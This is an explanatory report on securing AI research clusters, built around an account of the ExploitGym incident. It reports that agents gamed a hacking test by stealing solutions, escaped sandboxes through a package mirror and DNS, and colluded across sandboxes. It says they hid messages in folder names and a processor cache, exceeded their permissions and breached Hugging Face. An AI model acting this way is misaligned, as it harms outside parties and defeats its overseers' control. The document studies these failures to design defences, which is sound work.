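Like the intern, AI agents working on a cluster have permission to run code there. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI caused a much larger incident during a test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its models could be before deciding what safeguards they needed.

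The environment described in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 was a sandbox, an isolated place to run code that might do harm. Each run had its own container with ordinary tools, such as Python and a package installer, and separate controls determined what the container could contact. Several choices made the sandbox more useful for research but also easier to escape.

OpenAI gave containers a package mirror instead of direct internet access. Agents could install what they needed, installs were more reliable, and fewer machines contacted outside servers. These are good reasons to use a mirror, and many companies do. But the mirror needed internet access to fetch packages, and agents could send requests to it. The containers' isolation therefore depended partly on a program that OpenAI hadn't written and that had to accept requests from untrusted code.

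Many workloads also used the same credential for the mirror. This was probably the easiest arrangement for an environment that starts many short-lived containers, but it had the same weakness as the shared credential in the 100-job example. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) points out that the mirror couldn't distinguish between the workloads, so it couldn't treat one agent's requests differently from another's.

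Network rules varied by workload. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could install packages or read web pages through a controlled cache. A single strict rule would have blocked legitimate research, but every exception needed its own checks, and workloads with different rules could still share the same backend services.

Finally, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that it uses for customers. The software that blocks dangerous hacking requests would have stopped the models from attempting many of the tasks, so the test would have measured the safeguards instead of the models. This is a good reason to switch off blocking, but not monitoring. OpenAI later ran one of its production reviewing systems on records of the incident, and in preliminary experiments the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A system that only alerted staff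 needn't have affected the scores.

### How far the agents got

Models under evaluation exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the tasks. Some tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and OpenAI found that these were a significant reason the agents started looking for a way out of the sandbox.

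The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes helped each other cheat between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent's discovery could therefore do damage through hundreds of other agents as well.

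At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained root on at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. It took them less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single server to controlling parts of several clusters. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test or a related one.

The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI said some accounts used by programs had too many permissions, which helped the agents spread from one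 machine to the rest of the cluster. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

### From the first alert to the link with Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
| July 5 | After the mirror had failed under heavy use, responders found that an intruder had administrator access to it. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. |
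| July 6 | OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online, with the known flaw blocked and no shared credential for new workloads. |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resumed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
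| July 20 | OpenAI connected its own incident with the one at Hugging Face. |

On June 27, the agents were still two weeks from breaking into Hugging Face. The on-call staff may have thought the alert was normal, since a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking. But the activity was on OpenAI's own research network, which wasn't the target. Stopping the run to check would have delayed one evaluation, probably by a few days at most.

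In May, an internal team at the company had noticed an agent using the internet without permission, but the responders apparently didn't know this. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand on July 5 how much the agents were cooperating. They repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents found others within days of the restart.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, made a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He said that OpenAI had assessed the risk once, at the start of a long test, but should have reassessed it each time the model gained new abilities or access. By that standard, the discovery on July 5 that an intruder had administrator access called for reassessing the whole test as well as repairing the mirror.

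Even on July 19, staff were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents had read the 956 secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Hundreds of agents can do a great deal in five and a half hours, though that response time might be acceptable against a human intruder, who has to sleep and read documentation.

OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face partly by chance. Its responders found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. Until then, OpenAI had thought of itself as a customer that the intrusion might have affected, and on July 17 it had asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

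### What OpenAI closed, rebuilt and stopped

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. They cut off the research containers' outbound network access and later removed the mirror from that environment. Every workload there also had to run inside a small virtual machine, which suggests that some had previously relied on containers alone.

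The shutdown then extended to research. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of internal models most responsible for the incident and locked up their weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model, which it had never intended to release, and its derivatives. Four days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. Less risky hacking tests didn't restart automatically either. According to Axios, OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices.

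The public record includes no monetary estimate of the loss, but it was clearly much larger than the few days OpenAI would have lost by stopping one evaluation in June. The company has since begun a longer redesign of its research security.

Hugging Face had to clean up as well. It says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also started replacing other secrets as a precaution. None of this work served Hugging Face's own research, so part of the cleanup resulting from OpenAI's design choices fell to a company that had no say in them.

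### Basic failure or stronger attacker?

Many security specialists consider the incident an ordinary failure of segmentation. Horatau argues that engineers have known for decades that sandboxes eventually fail, and that OpenAI put a service with internet access where every agent could reach it. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of an AI security company, told The Stack that agents didn't need a connection to the mirror. They could have asked a person or another agent for packages, which would appear in a read-only folder.

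Keirstead's design would have removed the route the agents used. For a fixed test like ExploitGym, it might not slow research much, because staff can work out which packages most tasks need and supply them beforehand. It would slow open-ended experiments more, because a researcher often doesn't know what she needs until something fails to install. If a person had to approve each request, she would again have to wait for a reviewer.

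The August report shows that OpenAI's tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, so Keirstead was wrong to say in July that there seemed to be no monitoring of the environment. This strengthens the case for segmentation in one way, because the company had warnings and still let the test continue. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) notes that the attack was noisy, with more than 17,000 recorded events at Hugging Face, and that defenders can use this noise to detect similar attacks.

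The other interpretation is that OpenAI's design was reasonable until its models became much better at hacking. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness, given what it knew about the threat at the time. The agents found several flaws in a commercial product that customers couldn't have patched, because nobody had reported them. They also got into Hugging Face, which was running a production service and had no part in designing the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, concludes that basic precautions alone can't stop autonomous agents. It recommends treating each agent as a privileged insider with strict limits.

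In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Models may have become too capable for the industry's usual precautions, or several companies may have been careless in the same way. Both are probably true to some extent.

OpenAI was probably not entirely surprised, though. It was running ExploitGym because it suspected that its models were good at this, and 700 of the tasks had each been solved by at least one model. On July 1, an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk about protecting sandboxes from models that try to take over the machine in an "overzealous" attempt to help. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident like this one.

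Most of what the public knows about the design comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in emphasising how unusual the attackers were. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Greenblatt's investigation was more independent because its investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, not the quality of its safeguards.

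The agents probably first got out because they were stronger attackers, and then got as far as they did mostly because segmentation was weak. Better segmentation might not have prevented the first break-in to the mirror, because that depended on an unknown flaw. But narrower permissions would have made it harder to get from one machine to 956 secrets. Faster updates might also have helped, because one of the flaws the agents used inside OpenAI on July 19 was already public.

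OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but the agents still broke into the rebuilt mirror, which suggests that the credential was not the only problem. Removing one thing that jobs share does limited good if they still depend on the same vulnerable service.

Horatau also blames the July cleanup for leaving behind a key that another model later used to regain administrator access. But OpenAI's timeline dates the theft of such a key to July 13, a week after the rebuild, so the key was probably there because nobody had noticed the second break-in.

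Restarting the tests on July 7 is the hardest decision to defend on either interpretation. Before June 27, OpenAI could reasonably have believed that its mirror was a safe compromise. By July 5, it knew that an intruder had taken control of the mirror during a test of models trained to be persistent. Two days later, it resumed the same kind of test with a repaired version of the same product, which still had a route to the internet.

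## Which controls protect a research cluster at a tolerable cost?

The least burdensome controls on a research cluster work automatically. They limit what the arithmetic experiment can reach, so nobody has to read the researcher's sixty lines before she runs them. All of them still impose some burden, and attackers or AI agents have already found ways around several.

### Blocking outbound connections

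Under default-deny egress, a job can connect to an outside address only if the address is on an approved list. A malicious grading tool can still read the researcher's checkpoint, but it can't send the file directly to the attacker's server. OpenAI had this rule in its research environment by June 2024. It kept the list short by reaching cloud services over private connections, which don't need a route to the internet.

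The researcher notices the rule when she needs something that isn't on the list, such as a dataset on a university's website. If this happens once a month and approval takes half a day, she loses 2.5% of a 20-day working month, or less if she has other work to do while she waits.

Default-deny egress fails when an allowed destination can relay traffic elsewhere. On July 9, 2026, during the Hugging Face incident, an agent tried to reach the internet from a virtual machine it had taken over, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package mirror, which had its own connection.

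Approved websites can accept data as well as supply it. In May, agents at OpenAI used access tokens they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face through a web cache meant for reading pages. Blocking everything except download requests would have helped, but some old websites accept changes through those too. Willison describes agents that collaborated on a public wiki of this kind, and thinks their sandbox relied on the "quite naïve" assumption that a download request can't change anything.

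Almost every program also needs DNS, the service that translates a website's name into a network address. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on September 20, an OpenAI agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot. A laboratory can close this gap by answering lookups only for approved names. This adds almost no work for researchers, but someone has to remember to set it up.

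### Package mirrors and checksums

Once a cluster blocks direct connections, a package mirror keeps installs working. The researcher types the same command as before, and pip fetches the grading tool from the internal server. The laboratory can scan packages there, block a bad one for everyone, and look up which jobs installed it. Researchers lose little time beyond a short wait when they are the first to request a package.

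Fixed versions are safer with checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. If the researcher's list of versions includes checksums, pip won't install a file that somebody has altered since she made the list. Tools can write the list in seconds. Checksums don't protect her if the version was already malicious when she chose it.

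The mirror itself needs protection because so many jobs use it. At OpenAI, agents could write to the mirror as well as read from it, and from May 2026 they left each other messages there. They used credentials OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in July, the agents put messages in folder names.

A safer design gives jobs a read-only copy of the packages and uses a separate program, which the jobs can't contact, to fetch new ones. The researcher may then have to wait for that program to fetch her grading tool, which should take minutes if the program runs automatically.

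### How long should a new release wait?

A mirror can also block any release less than, say, two days old. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 after about two and a half hours, so nobody following this rule would have installed them. The main disadvantage is that security fixes are delayed too.

Suppose a laboratory with no waiting period has a 26% chance per year of installing a malicious release, as in the earlier example with 3,000 packages. Suppose also that malicious releases stay undiscovered for six hours on average, with the chance of remaining undiscovered falling exponentially. Finally, suppose that each day's delay in installing fixes adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a break-in through a known flaw. With a wait of w days, the total yearly risk is roughly

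26% × e^(−4w) + 0.1% × w.

| Waiting period | Risk from malicious releases | Risk from late fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| 1 day | 0.48% | 0.1% | 0.58% |
| 2 days | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.21% |
| 7 days | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 30 days | Almost 0% | 3% | 3% |

The best wait is a little under two days. The figure for late fixes is a guess. A laboratory with many services open to the internet should probably use a higher figure and wait less.

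The exponential curve also understates how long some malicious code goes undiscovered. The false torchtriton package was available for about five days over Christmas 2022, so a two-day wait would have stopped only the early installs, while a week would have stopped them all. Some malicious code stays hidden for months, longer than any practical waiting period. Discovery might also slow down if every careful organisation waited, because a user was the first to report the LiteLLM malware. But security companies scan new packages anyway, so discovery wouldn't depend entirely on less careful users.

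A laboratory can let urgent fixes skip the waiting period for new releases once somebody has read the change. It shouldn't rely on the developer's description, since an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix. Researchers who need last night's PyTorch will also want an exception. The platform team could build and check one nightly version each morning so that researchers don't have to make separate requests.

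### Model files that contain only numbers

A laboratory can stop malicious pickle files from running by accepting only formats that can't contain instructions. The best known, safetensors, stores the name, type and shape of each array of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and doesn't run anything from the file.

Saving a new model in a format that holds only arrays takes the researcher almost no extra work. Older models take more, and nearly half of the popular models in the PickleBall study still used pickle. The laboratory can run a conversion service that opens the pickle file in a sandbox with no network or credentials and saves only the arrays. A ten-minute conversion of a model that thirty researchers use works out to twenty seconds each. A checkpoint may also hold Python objects that the new format can't store, such as the program's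 position in its training data, so researchers may need to save those separately.

Some models still need their own Python code, which the format does not check. The weights themselves can also be harmful. Someone could train a coding model to add vulnerabilities to programs in certain situations, and its weights would still load safely from any format.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things, such as open a file. In an ordinary container, these calls go to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, intercepts many of them before they reach that kernel. The Stack explains that this makes a direct attack harder, but an attacker might break into gVisor and attack the host's kernel from there. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses processor features to separate it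 from the host. OpenAI chose microVMs for its agents' sandboxes.

How much gVisor slows a job depends on how often the job makes system calls. Young and colleagues found in 2019 that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked file access, which is probably much faster now.

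These were general tests of gVisor, but we can use them to roughly estimate the slowdown for AI work. If a training job spends 5% of its time on simple system calls and gVisor makes those calls take 2.2 times as long, the whole job takes 6% longer. If the job spends 30% of its time on them, perhaps because it reads millions of small images, it takes 36% longer. The researcher could avoid much of that slowdown by packing the images into a few large files.

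A microVM mainly adds start-up time and memory. Amazon designed Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, to start one in about an eighth of a second with about five megabytes of extra memory. This overhead is negligible in a forty-minute experiment. But training a model to program may require a million separate sandboxes, and starting them would take about 35 hours of machine time, spread over many machines. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk on OpenAI's sandboxes, says that research and products both need security and reliability but have different performance goals.

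GPUs complicate both approaches. gVisor passes GPU requests to the host's driver, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw there. It also supports only certain driver versions and functions, which could stop an engineer from trying a new feature on a new chip. A virtual machine can have a whole GPU and its own copy of the driver. That protects the host better, but small jobs can't share the GPU as easily. Most code that AI agents write doesn't need a GPU, so it can run in a microVM while the model runs on GPUs elsewhere.

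Stronger isolation may even save researchers some trouble. AI Builders Digest (2026) mentions a paper from Kimi, a Chinese family of models, which found that ordinary containers crashed or froze under the workloads of frontier models. The newsletter got this from the chief executive of Vercel, which sells microVM sandboxes, so the claim deserves some caution. He also pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped through the network connection to the package mirror, a route that a stronger virtual machine wouldn't have closed.

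### Expiring access and approval for weights

The short-lived credentials in the hundred-job example create almost no work for researchers because a program renews them. Permissions for people take more work because a person has to decide who gets them. By 2024, OpenAI handled these requests through an internal service named AccessManager. Permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless someone renewed them. People who can't find the right permission tend to request a much broader one, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions that would meet the user's need, and people checked its suggestions.

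A cluster can require more than one person to approve access to storage containing model weights. This stops a thief who has taken over a single account, and it makes theft harder for a dishonest employee. The delay depends on who can approve. Suppose approvers respond independently, with exponentially distributed response times that average two hours. If a researcher needs two particular people, she waits three hours on average. If any two of five people can approve, she waits 54 minutes on average. The larger group gives an attacker more accounts to try, but he still needs two of them.

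How often she has to ask for approval matters even more. At four runs a day, she would make 80 requests in a working month and spend 72 hours waiting, even with the group of five. If one approval covered the project for a month, she would wait 54 minutes. A monthly approval is less secure because a malicious package in any of those 80 runs could read the weights, though approving each run would prevent this only if the approvers also checked every package. Approvers who receive dozens of requests a week may also stop reading them carefully.

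Attackers can sometimes act as both the requester and the approver, as they did at LiteLLM in October 2026. Approvers therefore need a login that malware can't copy from their computers, such as a physical security key they have to touch.

### Remote coding machines

At Anthropic, engineers and their AI agents write code on remote virtual machines, not just on laptops. Agents there can connect only to approved destinations. Clinton says this restriction matters most when an agent reads outside text, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent might obey them, but it could send data only to a few monitored services.

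Clinton says companies used to adopt remote coding mainly to protect intellectual property, and that those with more experience of AI coding now also use it to contain agents. For a researcher who already works in a notebook on the cluster, the change would be small. Others may notice a slight delay when they type, and they can't work without a network connection. Clinton calls the move "relatively painless," but he works in security, and the developers might describe it differently.

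Remote machines would probably limit the damage from an attack like the one on TanStack, because the malware would land on a machine with access to one project and few places to send what it found, instead of on a laptop with years of accumulated passwords. Remote machines protect less against an attacker who already controls the laptop, because that attacker can use any remote session the laptop's owner has open.

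### Monitoring and fast shutdown

Monitoring lets an experiment start without approval and stops it if something looks wrong. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious alert reaches staff and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

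Monitoring doesn't make researchers wait, but it uses a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If 5,000 GPUs in a cluster were running such models, monitoring would need about 1,000 more. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $48,000 a day, about the cost of one monthly update of a 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier illustration. Monitoring everything this closely would be wasteful, and OpenAI required it only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, when they used tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement applied whenever the model used tools.

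The monitors hadn't been running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before.

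An alert is useful only if a person or an automated system acts on it. On September 20, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Anthropic has built a tool that acts earlier. It blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to a September report in Fortune (2026).

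Pausing a job before investigating an alert is usually cheap. A half-hour pause on 1,024 GPUs wastes 512 GPU-hours, or about $1,000. If a stolen model would cost the laboratory $100 million, as assumed earlier, it could afford almost 100,000 false alarms for each theft that pausing prevents. But this calculation leaves out the effect on researchers. Someone whose run stops every day will ask for an exemption, and a tired manager may grant it.

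Instructions to the model are even easier to add. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models tried to compromise systems outside the test less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for its coding product. But a laboratory can't rely on instructions as a barrier, because the models it most needs to contain might ignore them. Clinton similarly concluded, from a case in which an agent at Anthropic asked another agent for help, that limits should apply to what an agent can access and do.

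### OpenAI's controls in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI already had many of these controls in June 2024. The redesign it announced in August 2026 keeps most of the ideas but assumes that any single part may fail.

| | June 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | Approved destinations only | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, apart from a cached copy of the web where a task needs it |
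| Isolation of code | Containers, with gVisor for some higher-risk tasks | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code |
| Network layers | Rules for each workload in the cluster | Separate controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster |
| Support services | Limited permissions and private connections | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces services that jobs can still reach |
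| Testing | Internal and external teams simulate attacks | The same, plus regular automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| Exceptions | Allowed, with other controls to compensate | Other research jobs may fetch live web pages, case by case and under the same security controls |

OpenAI's 2024 design was reasonable for its time, but several of its protections could depend on one service. A second network layer helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each layer lets through one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail in one attack in 10,000. If both rely on the same DNS service, a single gap there can defeat both, and the chance that both fail stays near one in 100.

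The redesign also includes traps for intruders, such as decoys that no legitimate job would touch. These suit research because they add almost no burden when nobody is attacking. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop every evaluation of a particular type at once, so responders don't have to find hundreds of runs one by one.

### How far the redesign has got

Fairly quickly after the incident, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code, but many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. On August 26, the company said some research was "slowly resuming".

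The September escape through DNS showed that the new controls still had a serious gap. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time, and Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness there, said that all use of those models had stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. The second pause lasted 11 days. Including the two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI paused this training for 25 of the 95 days between July 20 and October 23, or about a quarter of the time. Other research continued during both pauses, so the company lost much less than a quarter of its work.

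In October, OpenAI went further and cut frontier training off from the live internet. Models now search and browse a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI could have dropped browsing tasks altogether, but its models need to practise finding information and using websites. A stored copy allows most of this practice, but it is less realistic because its pages become outdated and its sites can't respond to everything a model might try.

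OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment before training resumed. The models found several ways to combine flaws to escape a hardened virtual machine and run code on the host, as well as new routes to the internet. Agents in separate sandboxes also communicated through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on the same chip share. One agent changed the cache's contents, and another read the message by timing how long data took to fetch.

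These results support using several layers and are a good argument for automated attacks as a control. It is much better for OpenAI's own agents to find an escape route during a test than for another agent to find it during training. Some routes will be expensive to close, since completely blocking messages through a shared cache could leave some hardware idle.

Only part of the total cost is public. Experts told Fortune (2026) in early August that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time, the two pauses and permanent monitoring, any of which could cost more.

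### Matching controls to what a job can reach

Since strict controls are this burdensome, a laboratory shouldn't apply them to everything. It can sort jobs into risk tiers, each with its own controls, based on what a job could reach if its code were malicious and how likely the code is to be malicious. The label "research" is too broad to sort by, because it covers both a toy experiment and a test of the laboratory's most dangerous model.

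OpenAI's redesign partly follows this approach, with baseline controls for all research and extra protection for high-risk work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also divides controls by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse once customers have it. Dividing controls by stage is convenient, but a model can be dangerous at any stage.

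Three jobs illustrate how the tiers might work:

| | Toy model on public data | Fine-tune of unreleased weights | Test of untrusted agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Public data and its own folder | One valuable model | Only files prepared for the test |
| Trust in the code | Moderate | Moderate, after package checks | None |
| Packages | Anything on the mirror, including nightly builds | Fixed versions, at least two days old | Installed beforehand in a read-only folder |
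| Network | Mirror and approved sites | Mirror and the model's storage | None |
| Isolation | Container, away from sensitive jobs | Container on machines reserved for the project | MicroVM with two network layers |
| Approval | None | Two people, once a month | None for each run, once staff have approved the test |
| Monitoring | Basic logs | Alerts on unusual copying | Close monitoring with automatic shutdown |

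The arithmetic experiment belongs in the first column if it trains a small model from scratch. The researcher can start at once and change her code as often as she likes. A malicious grading tool could ruin her results or waste GPU time, but the laboratory can accept both risks. It must still keep her job away from machines that hold unreleased weights, because a flaw like NVIDIAScape could let the tool escape its container.

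If the researcher uses her method to fine-tune an unreleased model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose, her code may stay the same, but the cluster now holds weights worth stealing. She gives up the newest packages and waits about an hour a month for approval, but can still run as many experiments as before. The remaining danger is that a malicious package passes the checks and hides a copy of the weights in output the job is allowed to write. A weight enclave could reduce this risk further, but would cost more.

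Staff should assume that an untrusted agent will attack its sandbox, so the sandbox must contain nothing worth stealing. The model's weights can stay on a separate server, which sends only commands to the sandbox and receives the results. The software that handles those results also needs protection, and OpenAI now requires strong isolation for any program that the model's output could compromise. Researchers mainly lose flexibility, because they have to decide beforehand which packages and web pages the agent will need.

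Tiered controls save a great deal of time if most jobs are harmless. Suppose a cluster runs 100 experiments a day: 80 toy models, 15 fine-tunes and 5 agent tests. If the strictest tier adds an hour to each job, applying it to every job delays researchers by a total of 100 hours a day. If the delay is instead one minute for each toy model, ten minutes for each fine-tune and an hour for each agent test, the total is just under nine hours.

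The scheduler should choose the tier from the permissions a job requests. If the researcher adds unreleased weights to her toy experiment, the scheduler can automatically move the job to a stricter tier. Having her rate the risk on a form would be slower, and she would have a reason to choose the lowest rating. The scheduler also needs to count indirect access. OpenAI's hacking tests had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a mirror that did.

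A job's tier can also change when the model improves. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, tests that had been acceptable with an older model needed stricter controls. Moving a risky test to another organisation doesn't lower its tier. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond their intended limits at two outside testing partners.

Slow, careful approval makes the most sense for the largest runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Two days of paperwork would add only about 7% to the length of a month-long run but would make a forty-minute experiment pointless.

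### Exceptions that outlive their reason

No set of tiers will fit every experiment. OpenAI said in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes vital and should come with compensating controls. For example, an engineer who needs root access to tune a program for a new chip could have it on a machine with no sensitive weights and no outside connection, so that a mistake there can't spread far.

Exceptions usually become permanent because nobody has a reason to remove them. An engineer finishes her work and forgets about the access. By then a colleague's script may depend on it, and after she leaves the company, nobody remembers what it was for. Removing it might break something, while leaving it seems harmless. Forgotten access played a part in the package attacks described earlier, when attackers returned to Ultralytics with an old token and LiteLLM's second compromise began with a key that nobody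 had revoked.

A laboratory that grants five exceptions a week and never removes any has 260 after a year. If each exception expires after 30 days, the laboratory has only about 21 at a time. If people renew a fifth of those due to expire, the number settles at about 27, which is few enough for a security team to read through.

If an exception expires during a training run, the run may crash, and the researcher will ask for a permanent exception next time. It is better to have the exception end when the job does. For other exceptions, the system can check whether anybody has used them recently, warn the owner a week before they expire, and make renewal quick if they are still needed.

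If half the researchers request an exception to the same rule, the rule probably doesn't fit the work, and the laboratory should change it or provide a safe alternative.

### When people work around a control

A strict control that many people evade can protect less than a mild one that they accept. Suppose a mild package check catches 80% of malicious releases and researchers bypass it for 5% of their installs, so it stops 76%. A strict check catches 95% but is slow. If researchers bypass it for 20% of their installs, it also stops 76%. If they bypass it more often than that, the mild check protects better.

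This assumes that malicious packages are spread evenly across installs, which probably overstates how many the strict check stops. A researcher is most likely to bypass a waiting period when she wants a package released that morning, and very new releases are the most dangerous. If half of the malicious releases are among the installs that bypass the strict check, it stops only 47.5% of them.

The laboratory could stop researchers from copying packages in from their laptops, for example by moving everyone to remote coding machines that don't accept such files. This is reasonable for jobs with access to valuable weights. But if the approved route is still slow, people will look for another, and each new restriction also blocks some legitimate work. Making the approved route faster is often a better use of the security team's time. For instance, Anthropic's tools encourage non-technical staff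 to put the apps they build on an internal hosting service. Clinton says this avoids "shadow IT", systems that staff set up without the security team's knowledge.

AI agents also look for workarounds, and they can be far more persistent than a busy researcher. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. It kept trying and eventually attacked the package mirror to try to reach the files. The attack failed, but later agents succeeded with a similar one.

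The network block and the task were each sensible, but together they gave the agent a reason to attack. Before a run starts, a laboratory can therefore check that the agent can finish each task with what is in the sandbox, and give it an acceptable way to stop if it can't. The check takes some preparation but saves the GPU time that agents would otherwise use on tasks they can't complete.

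## Can the most sensitive work be separated from free experimentation?

A laboratory can keep its most valuable model weights in a small, strict zone and let researchers experiment more freely outside it. This suits a lot of research, because most experiments don't need the laboratory's best model. It works less well for research that has to examine that model's internals, and it does little to protect ideas.

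### RAND's five levels

Discussions of how strict such a zone should be usually rely on the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop. The last column below combines the later RAND study of research methods with the draft standard for SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it typically demands |
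|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic good practice |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Divided networks, checks on suppliers, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
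| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | No outside network connection, only signed code near the weights, two people present in secure areas |

The top level is much harder to reach than the others. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at that level as equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

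### A strict zone inside a looser one

The SL5 draft of March 2026 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It puts all of a laboratory's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. That network contains weight enclaves, smaller zones that hold the weights of "covered models". The laboratory itself decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to be covered.

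Any work that needs direct access to these weights, including training, has to happen in an enclave. Programs can run there only if they have passed testing and carry a valid signature, which the accelerators also check. The draft bans notebooks and other interactive coding tools from the enclaves, so nobody can type a line of code there and see what it does.

The rest of the air-gapped network is the wider zone. Code that no person has fully reviewed can run there, inside physical or virtual machines with few privileges. In the draft, this arrangement is mainly meant for AI agents. A covered model running in the enclave writes an experiment, which then runs in the wider zone.

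An agent might still escape from its virtual machine, as OpenAI's models did in the company's own tests in 2026. An agent that escaped in the wider zone would reach a network with no route to the internet, but other teams' work would still be at risk.

The wider zone is less restricted, but its rules are still strict. All of its hardware, and every desk where someone can use it, must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. Red Zone rooms generally have no windows, and staff enter through two sets of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, which rules out phones and video calls.

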